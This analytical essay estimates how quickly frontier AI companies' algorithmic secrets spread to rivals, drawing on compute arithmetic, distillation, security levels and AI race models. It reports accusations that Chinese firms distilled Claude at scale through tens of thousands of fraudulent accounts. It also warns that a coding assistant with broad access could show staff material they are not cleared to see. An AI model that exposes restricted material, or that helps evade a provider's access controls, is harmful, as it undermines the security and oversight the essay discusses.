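Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese companies at seven months. It notes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new technique would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. A company with the average lag would therefore have about four months to learn the technique and test it.

But those four months start when the leader releases its model, which may be long after the discovery. If the leader had used the technique privately for ten months, as OpenAI did before releasing o1, the rival could have spent 14 months learning and testing it and still have trailed by only seven months. Applying the same subtraction to the six-month gap that AI 2027 assumes would have the same problem.

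A shortage of chips, by contrast, lengthens the gap. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying techniques can make up for a difference that large, partly because the leaders can copy too, especially from companies that release open models. MiniMax and Zhipu use more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They could presumably skip many of those experiments if they were receiving the leaders' methods complete and ready to use.

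The growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite show how large this effect could be. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows fifteenfold. A company with exactly the leader's algorithms but a tenth of its compute would then trail by

12 × ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 10 months.

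That is longer than the average gap Epoch AI measured, even with no lag in algorithms. Chinese companies must therefore have more compute than this assumes, better algorithms than the leaders, or some other way to catch up.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most likely other way. Epoch AI estimates that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat similar models with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a slightly smaller model preserved most of its mathematical ability, while much smaller copies did far worse on science questions. A company that wants a strong reasoning model still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

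Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, collects the accusations, which Anthropic made in February and June 2026. They cover at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of release. A company can evidently start distilling a new model almost at once, though learning how Anthropic trained it might take much longer.

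These counts come from a competitor, and nobody has verified them independently. They also differ so much between companies that they can't explain all of China's progress. Epoch AI assumes roughly 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per exchange, which would give MiniMax more than 100 billion tokens but DeepSeek only about 1.5 billion, less than the 4 billion or so that DeepSeek used to distil its own R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek probably owes more of its progress to its own research, unless it took far more than Anthropic detected or also used other companies' models. SCSP cautions that a narrowing gap doesn't prove that distillation caused it.

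Distillation makes a capability gap too short as a guide to algorithms, as Buck and Anders point out, and its effect on the arithmetic is large. With the growth rates above, a seven-month gap means about 4.9 times less effective compute. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation is worth *d* times more compute to it, its lag in algorithms is

12 × ln(4.9 × *d* / 10) / ln 3 months.

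The lag is about zero for *d* = 2, about four months for *d* = 3, and about ten months for *d* = 5. All three values count as "several times", so the same measured gap is consistent with a rival that knows everything or one that is most of a year behind. Even a precise value for *d* would give only the lag in the algorithms of released models, and the leak lag is only part of that lag.

### Do companies have a "secret sauce"?

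Another approach is to ask how much secrets seem to matter in the first place. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the compute used in training. Their regression has the form

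ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder,

where *y* is the model's score. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, the company term captures a developer's usual advantage, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. They estimate *β* at 0.79, so ten times more compute multiplies the odds *y* / (1 − *y*) by about 2.2. Dividing any other term by *β* and raising 10 to the result converts it into compute. Shared progress over the period, for example, was worth 7.5 times more compute.

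Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. Which company built a model explains 14 to 18% of the differences between models overall, and up to 34% in some groups of major developers. They estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within a company, after allowing for compute and release date, a model near the top of the range was about 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Models from one company can presumably draw on the same secrets, so a large efficiency advantage isn't good evidence that a company has a secret its rivals lack.

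The company term doesn't isolate secrets either, because it also includes good data, skilled engineers and stronger models to distil from. It also misses secrets that spread quickly. The regression uses three periods of nine to twelve months, so a technique that reached every company within a few months would look mostly like shared progress. A small company effect could therefore mean that secrets are worth little, or that they are valuable and leak fast.

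The result for the best models is also easy to misread because it compares Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of 2025, which used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. An increase that large outweighs almost any technique. Rivals competing at the same time have much more similar amounts of compute, so a secret worth even a doubling of compute could decide which of them leads. The compute figures for the most secretive companies are outside estimates. Across all 809 models, the advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

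Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because their data don't cover the compute these models use while answering, so their analysis excludes the best-documented secret of the period. When they added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

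## What does the lag mean for head starts and racing?

A company that leads its rivals by a year can spend some of that year making its models safe and still finish first. If its secrets reach those rivals within weeks, it may lose much of that time. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would give America a reasonable margin for safety, such as six extra months of research on keeping superhuman AI under control, while a lead of one to two months would mean a breakneck arms race with no such margin. Whether leaks could shrink the longer lead to the shorter one depends on how much of it comes from secrets.

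### Leads built on compute

Leaks can't remove an advantage in chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, ten times as much compute gives the same gain as about 25 months of algorithmic progress (12 × ln 10 / ln 3).

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level sooner than that, because its own compute grows too. Suppose training compute again grows fivefold a year for everyone. A rival with 1/*C* of the leader's compute, using algorithms that are *L* months old, then trails by

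(12 × ln *C* + *L* × ln 3) / ln 15 months.

| Rival's compute | Head start if the rival's algorithms are current | 1 month old | 6 months old | 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 0 months | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| One third | 4.9 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| One tenth | 10.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 15.1 |

Cutting the lag in algorithms from six months to one month shortens the leader's head start by about two months in every row. This loss is most of its lead over a competitor with the same number of chips, but only a sixth of its lead over one with a tenth as many. At these rates, leaks matter more between American companies than between America and China, as long as China stays short of chips. Aschenbrenner doubted that China would stay short, because he thought it might eventually build more data centres than America.

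The threefold rate may be too low. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, ten times more compute makes up for seven to ten months of algorithmic progress, and a company whose methods are six months behind needs four to eight times the leader's compute to match it. But a company that is catching up can distil from stronger models, so this estimate probably overstates how quickly the leader's own methods improve.

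### If AI speeds up AI research

Secrets become much more important if AI accelerates the search for better algorithms. If that search becomes ten times faster, a six-month lag equals five years of progress at the old pace. At threefold a year, that is worth 3⁵, or about 240 times the compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, having ten times more compute than a rival gives a head start of only about two months, while the six-month lag in algorithms adds about five months.

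Adoption lag matters more too. A rival that heard of every technique immediately but needed three months to train a model would finish two and a half years behind, measured at the old pace of progress. It might do better to steal the weights of the AI that does the research, the theft Aschenbrenner feared most. These calculations also assume that useful ideas don't run out and that experiments don't have to wait for chips.

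The measured speed-up is still far below tenfold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

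Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research staff use 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, but it expects overall progress to speed up less than such figures suggest. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of improvements to algorithms. That record excludes whatever companies keep secret, so it can't settle whether progress has accelerated overall.

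If AI made algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, a six-month lag would be equivalent to a 2.5-fold difference in compute, up from 1.7-fold. The difference could be larger, because METR measured the improvement of whole models, which also depends on compute. If compute growth hasn't changed and capability tracks effective compute, algorithms would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace of improvement. A six-month lag would then be equivalent to a nearly sevenfold difference in compute.

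### Slower research with better security

Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security would slow research down. He argued that America would still do better at 90% of full speed with its secrets safe than at full speed with China stealing everything instantly.

Suppose a leader and a rival start level, and we measure progress in months of the leader's full-speed research. Over two years, a secure leader working at 0.9 of full speed makes 21.6 months of progress. A rival that gets no leaks and works at 0.5 makes 12 months of progress, so the leader finishes 9.6 months ahead. If the rival works at 0.95 without leaks, it makes 22.8 months of progress and finishes 1.2 months ahead.

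The insecure leader may also keep some of its lead. If its secrets take *L* months to leak, it stays about *L* months ahead of a rival that relies on them. Over *T* months, security produces the larger lead only if

*T* × (0.9 − *r*) > *L*,

where *r* is the rival's speed without leaks. With instant leaks, security wins over two years against any rival slower than 0.9. With a six-month lag, it wins only against rivals slower than 0.65. Aschenbrenner's claim therefore needs leaks to be fast and Chinese research to be considerably slower than American research without them. Nobody has measured *r*. Epoch AI doubts that companies short of compute can find new techniques faster than the leaders, because testing ideas takes chips, but DeepSeek's inventions suggest that *r* isn't close to zero either.

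Even if the trade is good for America, no company has much reason to make it alone. Over two years, a company that slows to 90% of its normal speed falls 2.4 months behind an American competitor that doesn't slow down, and it can't stop that competitor from leaking the same technique. Suppose four companies know a technique and each has an independent 30% chance of losing it to China. The chance that at least one does is 76%. If one company cuts its own risk to 3%, that chance falls only to 67%, but if all four do, it falls to 11%. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons and expected that only government involvement would produce the strictest security.

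### What better security would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would have to do at each of their five levels for algorithmic secrets. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Examples of measures | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multifactor login, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| 2 | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
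| 3 | Formal compartments, no personal devices, software that flags unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, soundproof rooms, rules on reporting relationships | Changes how the whole company works |
| 5 | Work only at approved sites, living quarters there, travel restrictions, nobody in two of the most secret compartments | Severe, with preparations that can take years |

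The last rule is especially awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Compartments are also hard to maintain with AI agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code could show staff material they have no permission to see. A company that restricts its agents to prevent this may lose some of the speed-up they provide.

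The specialists RAND consulted broadly agreed that the top security levels would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the cost. Those from intelligence agencies favored shielded buildings more than those from ordinary cybersecurity did. RAND doesn't estimate how much any level would slow research, so Aschenbrenner's 10% is only an assumption. The levels also can't be converted into months of leak lag, because they describe which attackers a company could probably stop.

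OpenAI provides a rare measurement of how tighter security affects research. On 7 August 2026, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips assigned to training Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use of chips on other models offset about 85% of the drop. This suggests that researchers can switch to other models when one is restricted. The measurement doesn't show how many discoveries they lost, and a rule that covered all secret work would leave them fewer alternatives.

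### The graphite story

Aschenbrenner's main historical argument for secrecy comes from the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. He reluctantly agreed to his colleague Leo Szilard's request not to publish the result. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Germany, wrongly concluded from his own measurements that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans had no published figure to check this against and turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed their project.

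Historians give Bothe's mistake less weight. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told German army officials that impurities could explain the bad result. The officials still chose heavy water, because they thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. In 1942 they concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small. Fermi's silence may have held the Germans back, but it probably didn't decide the outcome.

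Keeping a result out of a journal is also easier than keeping it from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in June 1945, a month before the first test. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The leak lag was very short, but the adoption lag was about four years, largely because the Soviets had to find uranium and build reactors. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimated that spying saved them a year or two. A Chinese company with stolen algorithms and too few chips would be in a similar position.

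### What secrecy hides

Keeping techniques secret from rivals also hides evidence of danger from everyone else. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were redacted, but outsiders can't check much of its reasoning.

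Buck expects this problem to get worse. A company whose AI has put it well ahead would have less commercial pressure to release its models, so outsiders would learn of new abilities later. More progress would also happen in two months, and the public might object only after the company had made irreversible decisions. This could give a few executives great power, since neither voters nor most of the company's staff would know what its AI could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

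American companies could also lose useful ideas if Chinese companies answered American secrecy with their own. Epoch AI points to two DeepSeek inventions, multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. DeepSeek published both, so American companies could use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on which techniques companies should share, a question they call highly contested.

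### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Secrecy can also affect how recklessly companies race. The best-known model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

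Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

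Ignorance is safest because teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge in the first row but safer in the second.

The model covers knowledge of rivals' capabilities and doesn't directly address knowledge of their techniques, but a leaked technique would change the capabilities themselves. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% chance of disaster. If a leak cuts its lead to 0.1, it accepts a 90% chance. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that leaks make racing more dangerous, but the model assumes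 that the more capable team always wins, that teams choose their safety level once, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

Changing those assumptions can reverse the result. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the weaker side sometimes wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the added danger when rivals learn they are close. The paper also cites Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. Germany's secrecy about its weak project had helped provoke the much stronger American project.

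*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk of disaster grows as AI gets further ahead of that research. Both companies race if the risk is low enough, and they can hold each other to a safe pace if it is high enough. In between, restraint can depend on how long each can hide a new model. A company that secretly speeds up gains an advantage until its rival notices, so cheating is worthwhile if the rival takes long enough to notice.

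Companies could therefore reveal how capable their internal models are while keeping their methods secret. METR's work at Anthropic is an attempt at this, though the redactions suggest that it is hard to disclose capabilities without also revealing methods.

Keeping a rival behind can also be dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, better security could make the leader more careful but its rivals less careful. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain that might avoid this, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the rival agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leader would have to decide which secrets it could safely share.
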